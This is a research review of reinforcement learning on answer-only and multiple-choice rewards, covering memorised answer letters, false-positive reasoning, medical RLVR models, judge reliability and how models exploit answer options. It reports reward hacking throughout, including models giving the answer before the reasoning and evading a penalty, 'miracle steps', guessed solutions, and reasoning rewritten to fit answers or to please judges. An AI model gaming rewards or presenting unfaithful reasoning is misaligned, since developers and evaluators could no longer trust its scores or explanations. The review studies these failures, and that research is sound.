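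A model can easily discover the correct letter for a multiple-choice question, as well as memorize it. Sixteen blind guesses at a four-option question almost always include the correct letter, so each training pass over a question the model can't solve can reinforce that letter. The model usually learns nothing from an open-ended question it can't solve.

Once the model always picks the right letter, the question stops affecting the weights, which limits the damage. But the question still counts as a success in the average training reward, so the developer may mistake memorisation for progress.

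There is little evidence on how often this happens. Guo and colleagues attribute part of the performance loss from changing the number of options to overfitting, but they didn't vary the number of passes, and the overfitting could be a preference for certain letters rather than memory of the answers. In Shao and colleagues' run with a single training question, an extreme case of repetition, the model still improved on other questions. But rewarding answers by coin flip improved the same model nearly as much, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of repetition.

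A developer could estimate how often a model relies on a stored answer letter by shuffling the options of training questions and testing the model again. On four-option questions where the model repeats a stored letter, shuffling cuts accuracy from 100% to 25%, a drop of 75 points. If accuracy across all the questions falls from 90% to 60%, the 30-point drop implies stored letters for 40% of them (30/75). Shuffling can also confuse a model that isn't using a stored letter, so a comparison with unseen questions would be a useful check.

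Shuffling the options on every pass during training would make a memorized letter useless. The model could still remember which option's text was correct, which takes only 2 bits when there are four options. That may be acceptable, because a model that remembers "accounts payable" as the answer to a question about current liabilities has learned a fact it can use elsewhere, whereas "C" is useless outside that question. Some questions, such as those with the option "both A and B", would need editing before shuffling.

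### Filtering out remembered answers

Reflection's filter for memorised definitions and formulas removes some questions that reward recall. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the company also dropped web-search questions that a model could answer without searching. A model that answers correctly without web access has either remembered the answer or guessed it, so the question gives it little incentive to practise searching.

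The filter for definitions can't work for mathematics, because whether a question tests recall depends on the model as well as the wording. Nothing in the wording of the $2^{24}$ problem suggests that it tests memory, and a model that hadn't seen it would have to count the divisors of 24. Finding questions whose answers a model remembers requires testing the model that will be trained. Reflection's filter for easy questions and Kimi's eight-guess test would catch some of them, but also many that are simply easy.

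A developer could use Wu and colleagues' completion test as a more specific filter, showing the model the first 60% of each training question and dropping the questions it completes exactly. This would miss paraphrased questions and work poorly on short ones, where the opening may already contain most of the information.

New questions avoid the problem of answers memorized in pretraining, at least until the model has trained on them too often. A program can generate any number of arithmetic problems, but in other subjects people or models have to write the questions, and a model may write one close to a problem in its training data. Changing the numbers in an existing problem takes less work. The old answer is then usually wrong, but a remembered method will still work, as Qwen's performance on altered benchmark problems suggests.

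## Grading the reasoning steps of models trained on answers alone

A correct answer earns the same reward whether the model reasoned soundly, guessed, copied or recalled it, so the most direct way to tell what a model has learned is to grade its reasoning separately from its answers. Schumann and Riezler (2025) did this before and after training on multiple-choice questions in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*.

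A Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters was trained on AQuA, a set of five-option mathematics questions. It was also tested on a four-option version of MATH and a six-option version of GSM8K, a set of school word problems. GPT-4.1 judged whether all the reasoning behind each correct answer was right. Process accuracy here is the share of correct answers with sound reasoning, and the rest are false positives. The table gives both measures in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

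| Model | AQuA, process | AQuA, answer | MATH, process | MATH, answer | GSM8K, process | GSM8K, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.0 | 41.9 | 45.7 | 45.1 | 66.0 | 55.6 |
| Ordinary training | 63.7 | 58.9 | 46.3 | 62.5 | 71.2 | 77.4 |
| Training adjusted for solvability | 65.0 | 59.5 | 50.0 | 62.6 | 73.5 | 78.2 |

Ordinary training raised answer accuracy by 17 to 22 points on all three tests. It also raised process accuracy on two of them. On MATH, process accuracy changed by 0.6 points, which is too small to be meaningful with 200 graded questions. Multiplying the two measures shows roughly where the new correct answers came from. The last column below assumes that every wrong answer had unsound reasoning.

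| Test | Responses right and sound | Responses right but unsound | Unsound responses that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 20% → 38% | 22% → 21% | 28% → 34% |
| MATH | 21% → 29% | 24% → 34% | 31% → 47% |
| GSM8K | 37% → 55% | 19% → 22% | 30% → 50% |

Soundly reasoned answers made up the whole improvement on AQuA, but slightly more than half of the improvement on MATH came from false positives, which are correct answers with unsound reasoning. Unsound responses also became more likely to reach the correct answer on every test, a change that theories with fixed error rates leave out. Some of this may be harmless, because an untrained model often fails to finish or to state its answer properly, and the judge rejects a response for a single small error. Sound reasoning kept a clear advantage throughout, so training still favoured it.

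### Giving less weight to questions the model can't solve

Schumann and Riezler call a question solvable if the model's true pass rate is higher than random guessing would give. The true rate is unknown, so they estimate it from $G$ responses, of which $c$ are correct. They start by treating every pass rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update on the observed results, which gives a standard bell-like curve called a beta distribution. For a question with $n$ options, solvability is the part of that distribution above $1/n$:

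$$p_{\text{solvable}} = \int_{1/n}^{1} \text{Beta}(\mu;\; 1+c,\; 1+G-c)\, d\mu$$

They then multiply each response's advantage by this probability. Their starting point is Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = p_{\text{solvable}}\,\bigl(r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)\bigr)$$

The next table works this out for a correct response to a five-option question with 32 responses.

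| Correct responses out of 32 | GRPO advantage | Dr. GRPO advantage | Solvability | Adjusted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.57 | 0.97 | 0.6% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 3.11 | 0.91 | 8% | 0.07 |
| 6 | 2.08 | 0.81 | 50% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 0.69 | 95% | 0.65 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 28 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 100% | 0.13 |

The adjustment gives almost no weight to a lone correct answer, which GRPO weights most heavily, and gives the most weight when ten of 32 responses are correct.

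A separate experiment supports this pattern. The researchers sorted questions by how many of 32 responses were correct, took one correct response per question and trained Llama 2 7B to imitate 2,000 of them at a time. The model learned little from questions with very few correct responses. The benefit rose steeply as correct responses became more common, then declined steadily as the questions became too easy.

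The adjustment added 1.3 to 3.7 points of process accuracy and at most 0.8 points of answer accuracy. These effects are small but probably real (p-values of 0.008 and 0.0008 across the runs). The formula is also a weaker filter than it looks. When a model guesses blindly, its results fall above and below chance about equally often, so solvability averages slightly over 50% however many responses the developer samples. If weak distractors let unsound reasoning succeed 40% of the time on a five-option question, the formula will usually class it as solvable.

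The researchers also trained Aya, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads images, to pick where or when a photograph was taken. Ordinary training on places raised process accuracy from 47.0% to 50.2% on places and from 48.5% to 56.8% on years. Training on years also raised it more on the other task, by 10.7 points on places and 4.2 on years. Answer accuracy improved only on the task used in training. Training may also have taught shortcuts specific to each task, or the model may have learned to write in a way the judge rates highly.

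### Two medical models

Developers of medical models have trained on multiple-choice questions with less scrutiny of the reasoning. In *Med-RLVR* (2025), Zhang, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 questions from MedQA, most with more than four options. The model received a reward of 1 for the correct letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for breaking the required format, which put the reasoning and answer in separate tagged sections. The researchers read the model's responses during training and described six stages in its training.

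| Stage | Typical responses |
|---|---|
| 1 | Brief text that ignores the format |
| 2 | Correct format, very wordy reasoning |
| 3 | Correct format, more concise reasoning |
| 4 | Reasoning that opens with the answer and is much shorter |
| 5 | Step-by-step reasoning placed before the reasoning section |
| 6 | Concise reasoning back in its section, with some shortcuts remaining |

In the fourth stage, a response might begin by saying that C is correct and then explain why. A language model writes from left to right, so the explanation can't have led to the choice. Zhang and colleagues tried to penalise this behaviour, but the model switched to other wordings that still gave the answer early. They saw similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model. Penalising wrong answers made the behaviour more common and slightly lowered performance.

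They also count the fifth stage as reward hacking, but it is milder because the reasoning still precedes the answer. Even the third stage wasn't impressive. In their example, the model rejects four drugs in turn, each time as "not the best choice for this patient".

The model trained with reinforcement learning matched one given ordinary supervised training on MedQA and beat it by about 8 points on health questions from MMLU-Pro. But the supervised model answered without reasoning, so the comparison mainly shows that writing something before answering helps. The researchers didn't count how often each behaviour occurred or grade the reasoning.

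In *Beyond Distillation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report larger gains for AlphaMed. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on about 19,000 medical multiple-choice questions, rewarding only the correct boxed letter. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | 8B, before | 8B, after | 70B, before | 70B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58.72 | 76.19 | 78.42 | 87.52 |
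| MedMCQA | 56.21 | 64.47 | 72.53 | 75.09 |
| PubMedQA | 75.21 | 80.40 | 78.52 | 80.90 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical | 58.74 | 66.67 | 74.50 | 79.56 |
| GPQA, medical | 42.73 | 58.44 | 55.73 | 77.46 |
| MedXpertQA | 13.02 | 22.14 | 21.32 | 32.56 |

The models had trained on questions from the first two collections but not the other four. Training on closed-format questions didn't prevent large gains on other closed-format tests. Liu and colleagues also report that step-by-step reasoning emerged during training, but they didn't grade it. The starting models already followed instructions well enough to write numbered steps.

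Accuracy depended on the kind of closed question used in training. With 1,200 training questions from each source, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 58.96% after training on MedQA, 57.41% on MedMCQA and 55.71% on PubMedQA. Adding PubMedQA questions to the other two lowered the average. A program had generated the PubMedQA questions from research abstracts, with yes/no answers based on cues such as negation. The researchers attribute the weaker results to the questions' low information content. The yes/no format is another plausible cause, because a model can guess the answer or learn the cue.

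A model trained on only 2,400 easy questions, each of which it had answered correctly at least four times out of five before training, matched or beat a more elaborately trained medical model on several tests. The researchers warn that such scores may not reflect genuine reasoning. As with Lyu's models, some of the improvement could also come from putting answers where the grader checks for them.

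### The claim that answer-only rewards teach sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues make the strongest claim for RLVR in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Besides proving the theorem about average advantages, they graded reasoning on open-ended mathematics problems. They were responding to Yue and colleagues, who argued that RLVR only makes existing solutions more frequent. That argument was based on pass@K, the probability that at least one of $K$ attempts is correct. Untrained models catch up with trained ones on this measure when $K$ is large.

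Wen and colleagues reply that many of the untrained model's successes are luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the correct one at least once in 1,024 attempts. In one example, the untrained model wrongly assumes that a rhombus is a square, misplaces the point where its diagonals cross and still arrives at the correct answer, 480.

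Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. If $D$ of $G$ sampled responses qualify, it is

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \Big/ \binom{G}{K}$$

Suppose 8 of 64 responses have the right answer, but only 2 of those 8 are soundly reasoned. For K = 8, ordinary pass@K is 68% and CoT-Pass@K is 24%.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up on ordinary pass@K but stayed well behind on CoT-Pass@K, even at 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is especially useful because contamination can't explain it. The trained model's advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, and it showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes physics problems and less uniform answers.

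When the researchers repeated the training themselves, the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning rose slowly from the first steps onward. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct responses still had flawed reasoning.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found no such improvement in a smaller model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same collection of problems, and false positives stayed at about 30% of correct answers while accuracy rose. Before training, they had found rates of 20% to 40% in three models, one with 70 billion parameters. The two studies used different models and judges, and either difference could explain the disagreement. The model may still have learned something about reasoning. If accuracy rose from 20% to 60% while false positives stayed at 30%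 of correct answers, soundly reasoned answers would go from 14% of all responses to 42%, and false positives from 6% to 18%.

Later work has not settled the pass@K dispute. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training can make a model lose correct solutions it could already reach. In its simplified theory, a model has a common wrong approach and a rare correct one, and training can make it settle on the wrong approach before it samples the correct one. In a related result, the adjustment for solvability made the model's correct answers more consistent but reduced the share of questions it solved at least once in four attempts.

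*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RLVR changes a model's outputs without reshaping how it internally represents errors in arithmetic. This is compatible with Wen and colleagues' results, because a model can choose sound reasoning more often without representing mistakes differently.

### How often the graders err

All these measurements depend on a language model's judgement of other models' reasoning. Schumann and Riezler tested their judge, GPT-4.1, most thoroughly. It agreed with human graders on 97% of 200 GSM8K solutions, catching all 91 flawed ones and wrongly rejecting six of the 109 sound ones. In a second test, they changed one number in each of 200 worked AQuA solutions. GPT-4.1 had accepted 159 of the original solutions, and it missed the error in the altered versions of five of these.

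Both tests used fairly simple mathematics, and the judge seems less reliable on photographs. One question lists 1945, 1953 and 1961 as possible dates for a picture of a rugby match. The response states that the clothing fits the 1950s and 1960s, then gives 1961 as the answer. It includes no reason to rule out 1953, but GPT-4.1 accepted the reasoning.

Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter judge on much harder problems and ran it three times per response. A judge that accepts 10% of flawed reasoning would pass only 0.1% of it all three times if its errors were independent, but a model is likely to repeat its mistakes. The researchers checked difficult cases by hand and list the judge's fallibility as a main limitation. They also told the judge to count missing steps as errors, which puts a terse untrained model at a disadvantage against a trained one that writes everything out.

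Judges can also be too strict. Ding and colleagues found that several models flagged trivial faults, such as a fraction left unsimplified. A constant error rate mostly shifts the scores before and after training together, so the bigger danger is that training changes the error rate. Suppose half of a model's correct answers have unsound reasoning, and training polishes that reasoning so that the judge accepts 30% of it instead of 20%. Process accuracy then rises by five percentage points, even though the reasoning is no sounder.

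### Whether the written steps produced the answer

Even a perfect judge could only establish that the written reasoning is sound, and a model can write a sound argument for an answer it has already chosen. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tests whether answers depend on the reasoning. Its first measure, which resembles TRACE, compares the probability of the model's final answer after part of the reasoning with its probability after all of it. A score near zero means that the reasoning made almost no difference. The second measure tests whether another model reaches the same conclusion from the reasoning alone, with the answer removed, as it does when it also sees the question.

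The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 puzzle and algorithm tasks. The first score fell on 19 tasks and the second on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. They then trained the model to answer without reasoning. This beat training with reasoning by an average of 5.3 points on tasks where both scores had ended up low, but trailed it by 18 points on the others. RLVR can therefore improve answers even when the written reasoning contributes little to them, including on tasks that mostly aren't yes/no questions.

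However, an answer can depend on unsound reasoning. Schumann and Riezler used a similar early-answer measure to choose among several correct responses to the same question. In all six comparisons, choosing this way yielded sound reasoning less often than choosing at random. Choosing the longest response did even worse, so one likely reason is that longer reasoning delays the answer and leaves more room for mistakes.

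On eight tasks where both scores had been close to zero, they rose when the model imitated 64 explanations from a stronger model before RLVR. The first score ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and the second at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Yu and colleagues also raised both scores by adding either score to the reward, with no clear loss of accuracy.

### Rewarding sound steps

A developer can also use a judge during training to reward correct answers less when their reasoning is flawed. Ding and colleagues give 1 for a correct answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a correct answer with flawed reasoning and −1 for a wrong answer. Because GRPO compares each response with its group, it encourages flawed responses only while wrong responses outnumber sound ones, so the effect of the 0 changes as the model improves. With two sound, two flawed and 12 wrong responses, the mean reward is −0.625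 and a flawed response has an advantage of +0.90. With ten sound, four flawed and two wrong, the mean is 0.5 and the advantage is −0.71.

The researchers chose this design because an earlier trial, which treated correct answers with flawed reasoning as failures, raised AIME scores but slowed early progress. With the new reward, these false positives declined during training, and the model outscored the ordinary version at nearly every checkpoint on two years of AIME exams and on GPQA, a science test.

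The judge, too, could earn rewards by guessing during training, because deciding whether a solution contains an error is a yes/no task. Ding and colleagues therefore also required it to say where the first error occurs and reduced its reward according to how far off its answer was.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, graded solutions using a separate marking scheme for each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes, and a 4-billion-parameter model learned to score solutions against them from 0 to 10. The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on these scores and another on final answers. On AIME 2024, with 1,024 attempts per problem, the copy trained on scores solved 62.6% of problems with sound reasoning, compared with 26.7% for the other. It also did better when only the final answer counted, at 83.9% compared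 with 57.9%.

The title refers to solutions that jump to the right result without a valid derivation. These jumps fell from 175 to 50 in the graded responses. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because longer solutions contain more chances for error. The jumps probably involve recall. When the answer-trained model had to answer without reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the correct one for 83% of the problems with such jumps, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of false positive.

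Of the solutions to which the scoring model gave full marks, 17.6% were still false positives. Gemini both supplied the training scores and graded the final test, so the test could favour a model trained to satisfy Gemini, although a human check found no such preference. The scorer also stays fixed while the model changes. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) identifies this weakness in step-level rewards generally, along with the labour of collecting data for them.

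Similar names for different measures can also make it hard to tell what a remedy achieved. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that rewarding only the reasoning steps raised a small model's "CoT-Pass@1" from 0.33 to 0.64, but the term there refers to correct final answers, unlike in Wen and colleagues' work. On the paper's separate measure of valid reasoning, the best result was 0.60, from a reward weighted 90% on the steps and 10% on the answer.

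### From small models to large ones

Most of these training runs used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Small models fail more often, which leaves more room for lucky answers, so their false-positive rates are probably higher than those of the best models on the same questions. But developers also give stronger models harder questions.

Mang and colleagues tested larger models on 32 problems that their 4-billion-parameter model had solved only through flawed reasoning. Flawed reasoning also led to 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. The problems were chosen for being prone to such false positives, and newer models may do better, but greater ability had not eliminated them.

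The largest model for which there is evidence that RLVR itself improves reasoning is Wen and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model, which was trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. AlphaMed's larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on multiple-choice questions, so it is the closest match to the case in dispute. Grading its stored responses from before and after training would not require a new training run, but it would require judges who can tell sound clinical reasoning from a plausible explanation.

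## How finished reasoning models use the options they are given

One way to test whether a finished model depends on answer options is to hide them and measure how far its score falls. This is simpler than grading the model's reasoning, which requires a judge that can follow it. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) ran this test on 27 language models and 15 benchmarks in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*. They presented questions in five ways: the question alone, the question with its options, the options alone, the question with options shown only after the model had reasoned, and the question with one option, sometimes the correct one, replaced by "none of the above".

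### The same questions with and without options

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and Raman and colleagues report even larger gaps for reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 must be an exception, because it scored 77.34% without options and could gain at most 23 points.

Lucky guesses explain part of the gap. If a model solves a share $A_{\text{open}}$ of the questions without options and guesses blindly at the rest when it has $k$ options, its expected score is the part in brackets below. The researchers call any score above that exploitation:

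$$E = A_{\text{MC}} - \left(A_{\text{open}} + \frac{1-A_{\text{open}}}{k}\right)$$

For example, a model that solves 60% of questions without options should reach 70% with four options by guessing on the rest. If it scores 92%, its exploitation is 22 points. Nearly every model scored higher than guessing would explain.

Models can also calculate a wrong answer and pick the nearest option. This accounted for about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. Strict grading probably accounts for some of the others. The grading program marks 3.1416 wrong if the reference answer is 3.14, but a model that sees 3.14 among the options will choose it.

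However, the gap remains even with lenient grading. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compares multiple-choice scores with answers that models computed by writing code. The multiple-choice scores were 20 to 39 points higher, even after they were corrected for guessing and any computed answer within 20% of the reference was accepted. Wrong answer keys widened the gap, since a model can often pick the keyed option even when the key is wrong. Removing the questions with wrong keys raised the computed scores by 6 to 18 points and the multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6.

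*From Small to Large* (2026) reports that hiding the options of 2,576 medical questions lowered the accuracy of 12 models by 31.3 points. Liu and colleagues, who built ReVeL, report that multiple-choice scores were inflated by up to 20 points in their own tests.

None of these gaps measures cheating. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, points out that choosing an answer is easier than producing one and that the two formats are graded differently. A person who can't recall the capital of Kazakhstan may still know it well enough to recognise it in a list.

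*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) separates recognising the right answer from eliminating wrong ones by pooling the options of several questions. The model has to match an answer to each question, so it can still recognise the right one but can no longer find it by ruling out three others. On a reading test, the six models that had scored above 80% lost at most 14 points, while the five that had scored below 77% lost 15 to 24. On MMLU-Pro, the strongest model lost only one point. The longer prompt doesn't seem to be the cause, because scores didn't fall when the pool had the same number of options but no wrong answers written for those questions. Strong models therefore seem to gain mainly from seeing the right answer, and weaker ones more from rejecting wrong ones.

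### Reasoning before the options appear

Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores are still a fair guide to how well a model answers open-ended questions if the model reasons before seeing the options and then picks a letter immediately. The answers remain easy to grade, and the model can't work backwards from the options.

The evidence for this comes mostly from models without reasoning training, because most reasoning models can't name a letter without reasoning again. The researchers could switch off this second round of reasoning only in the Qwen3 models, which gained more from seeing the options at the start than any non-reasoning model did. The procedure also loses some correct answers. Qwen2.5-32B often worked out the right answer and then chose the wrong letter, so the researchers gave credit if either the answer or the letter was right.

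Researchers tested reasoning models on four-option questions in which "none of the above" replaced the correct option a quarter of the time and a wrong option the rest of the time. Accuracy was 2 to 15 points lower than with ordinary options, even though the models had reasoned before seeing any options. When the right answer was missing, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model chose "none of the above" 58% of the time and a wrong option 42% of the time. When the right answer was present, it rejected "none of the above" 94% of the time, so it wasn't simply avoiding an unfamiliar choice or drawn to it.

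Options can also lower a reasoning model's score. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models stories in which characters move objects and mislead one another, then asked what each character believes. Removing the options raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 54.9% to 69.1%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 62.9% with reasoning switched on, but fell from 55.7% to 51.0% with reasoning switched off.

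Gong and colleagues conclude that options lead reasoning models to look for a match instead of following the story. The limit on response length could be another cause of wrong answers. They capped responses at 2,048 tokens where the model allowed it, and R1's wrong answers clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the same length. One of these questions has 15 options, and a model that considers each one may reach the limit before it answers. Forcing Qwen3-8B to stop and answer after 1,500 tokens raised its score to 70.6%, which fits this explanation.

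Hiding the options until the model had finished reasoning helped on these stories, where the answer is a definite place or object. It didn't help on two tests with more open-ended questions, such as why one child smiles at another. A model can reach a sensible explanation that matches none of the options.

### Options without the question

Leaving out the question is the most direct way to test how well a model can guess the answer from the options alone. In Raman and colleagues' study, every reasoning model scored higher on this test than every non-reasoning model. The best, Qwen3-32B, scored 13 points above chance. Harder distractors reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Reasoning models gained more from MMLU-Pro's ten options than non-reasoning models did from MMLU's four.

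In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from 1,000 questions in each of three benchmarks. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a school science test. These scores don't mean the models relied on superficial cues. With the full question, reasoning raised accuracy in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. With the options alone, it did so in only 15, and longer reasoning hardly helped.

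The researchers read 180 of the ARC responses and sorted the strategies into five kinds. Four were recalling relevant facts, rejecting options that are false in themselves, noticing what the options have in common, and inferring the missing question. The researchers considered these largely legitimate because they use the skills the question was meant to test, or more demanding ones. The fifth was relying on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Responses that used shallow cues were more often wrong on ARC. When models tried to reconstruct the question, their version matched the original 83% of the time if they answered correctly and 9% of the time if they answered incorrectly.

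Poorly written options still reward shallow strategies. One question asks what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. This strategy no longer worked when the researchers changed the right answer to a kitchen item.

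More recent models can do much better when given only the options. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. In one, about what a child under 14 may legally do, two of the options are "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Anyone who knows the civil code will recognise the first as its wording without seeing the question.

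Ovcharov tried to remove such questions with a test much like Kimi's. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given each set of options eight times in random order, and Ovcharov dropped a question if Haiku chose the correct answer at least five times. This left 8,128 questions. The table shows other models' scores on the options alone, in per cent. The last column subtracts what each model would have scored just from its preference for certain letters.

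| Model | Accuracy without the question | Points above letter preference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5 | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3 | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0 | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.7 | +1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (used as the filter) | 20.4 | −4.3 |

Llama's score looks better than R1's only because Llama answered A 92% of the time and A was the most common correct letter. Memorization doesn't seem to explain the high scores, even though the questions have been public since 2024. Gemini could reproduce a hidden wrong option almost word for word in 8.6% of the cases tested, but when the question was withheld, it did no better on those items than on others.

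The result matters for developers who filter training questions, because a filter based on what one model can guess won't necessarily work for a stronger model. Training is meant to make a model stronger, so questions that pass the filter at the start may become guessable later, and a developer would have to repeat the test during training.

### Yes/no questions asked both ways

A model can lean towards one answer on yes/no questions, even though they have no distractors to exploit. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for this by asking whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. They used 4,834 question pairs on subjects such as locations, film release dates and book lengths. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes.

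Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered that the Ajay River in India isn't south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because the two are in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 responses, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In other pairs of questions, models changed facts, such as a film's release date, to fit their answers.

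The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 points and the errors went in the direction that the model favoured on similar questions. GPT-4o-mini was inconsistent on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a modest allowance for reasoning, on 0.04%. The wording of a question might affect which facts a model recalls, which would produce the same pattern without any rationalising. However, Arcuschin and colleagues could partly predict this bias from the model's internal state before it had written any reasoning.

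The low rates for reasoning models are reassuring, but they don't show how training on yes/no questions affects a model. A model that always answers "no" would earn the reward on half of these questions, unless it had to answer both versions of a question correctly, as in *DeepTheorem*'s tests.

Closed formats also seem to change how models use images. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models the same questions in open-ended, yes/no and multiple-choice form. When three models had answered an open-ended question correctly, they failed at least one closed version of it more than 15% of the time. Some inconsistency is expected, because some of the correct open-ended answers will have been lucky.

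Attention, the internal weighting that determines how much a model draws on each part of its input, can vary with the format of the question. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of attention on the relevant part of the image was 19% for open-ended questions, about 12% for yes/no questions and 13% for multiple-choice questions. The model might need to look less when a question is easier, so Fan and colleagues tested whether the drop mattered by increasing attention to the relevant area while the model answered closed questions. Accuracy rose by about 1.3 points on a general test and by 2.0 to 2.9 points on one that requires finding small details. This suggests that the reduced attention causes some errors, but the gains are too small to support their claim that it is the main cause.

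Liu and colleagues later trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, among other models, on multiple-choice and rewritten questions. The model already attended less to the image in closed formats before that training, so the training can't have first caused the difference.

### Guess-and-check in science problems

Models also take shortcuts when a question has no answer options. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* examines 3,528 solutions by 11 models to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. It counts a correct solution as "hacked" if a search, a guess or a remembered formula replaces the step the problem was meant to test. When asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope, one model abandoned its analysis, gave a parabola from memory and added a two-line justification.

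A panel of language models flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition-level problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions. Among answers marked correct, the share flagged ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

Some of these verdicts are debatable. In the paper's main mathematical example, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated their size from the number's sixth root, tested nearby numbers and found six that worked. The paper calls this a hack because it replaces the intended derivation. But every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so multiplying the six primes together proves the answer is right. A developer might be happy to reward that solution.

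The panel agreed with human experts on 75.4% of solutions. It missed 39% of those the experts considered hacked and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones. The paper treats its figures as lower bounds because of the missed hacks, but with those error rates the panel would overstate any true rate below about 30%. False alarms must be rarer on easy problems, because the panel flagged so few solutions there, but it still isn't safe to assume that the lower figures are underestimates.

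The researchers also told three of the models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to say that they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of answers that were both correct and unflagged fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems, so they can evidently hold back many guesses when a guess has no value.

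The paper's comparisons give only limited support to its untested suggestion that RLVR causes the behaviour. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, had the highest share of flagged solutions. The share fell from 49.5% to 37.0% across successive versions of GPT-5, from 5.1 to 5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% in Gemini. In Claude Opus it fell from 50.3% to 20.4%, then rose to 35.2%. If more reinforcement learning always led to more guessing, newer versions should mostly have got worse. But they are also better at solving the problems honestly, which could hide such an effect.

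### Looking for the effect of training

If a finished model uses options well, closed-format training may not be the reason. Pretraining text contains many exam questions and advice on how to guess. A model that knows more law or chemistry will also recognise more right answers, however it was trained.

Comparing reasoning models with other models doesn't settle whether RLVR teaches models to use the options, because the models differ in many other ways too. The DeepSeek models in Raman and colleagues' study are Llama and Qwen models trained to imitate R1's responses, with no reinforcement learning of their own. If reinforcement learning taught R1 to use the options, these models could have learned to do so from its responses. R1 was trained on multiple-choice questions and still gained almost nothing from the options in Ovcharov's test, though the subject and language were very different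 from those of its training questions.

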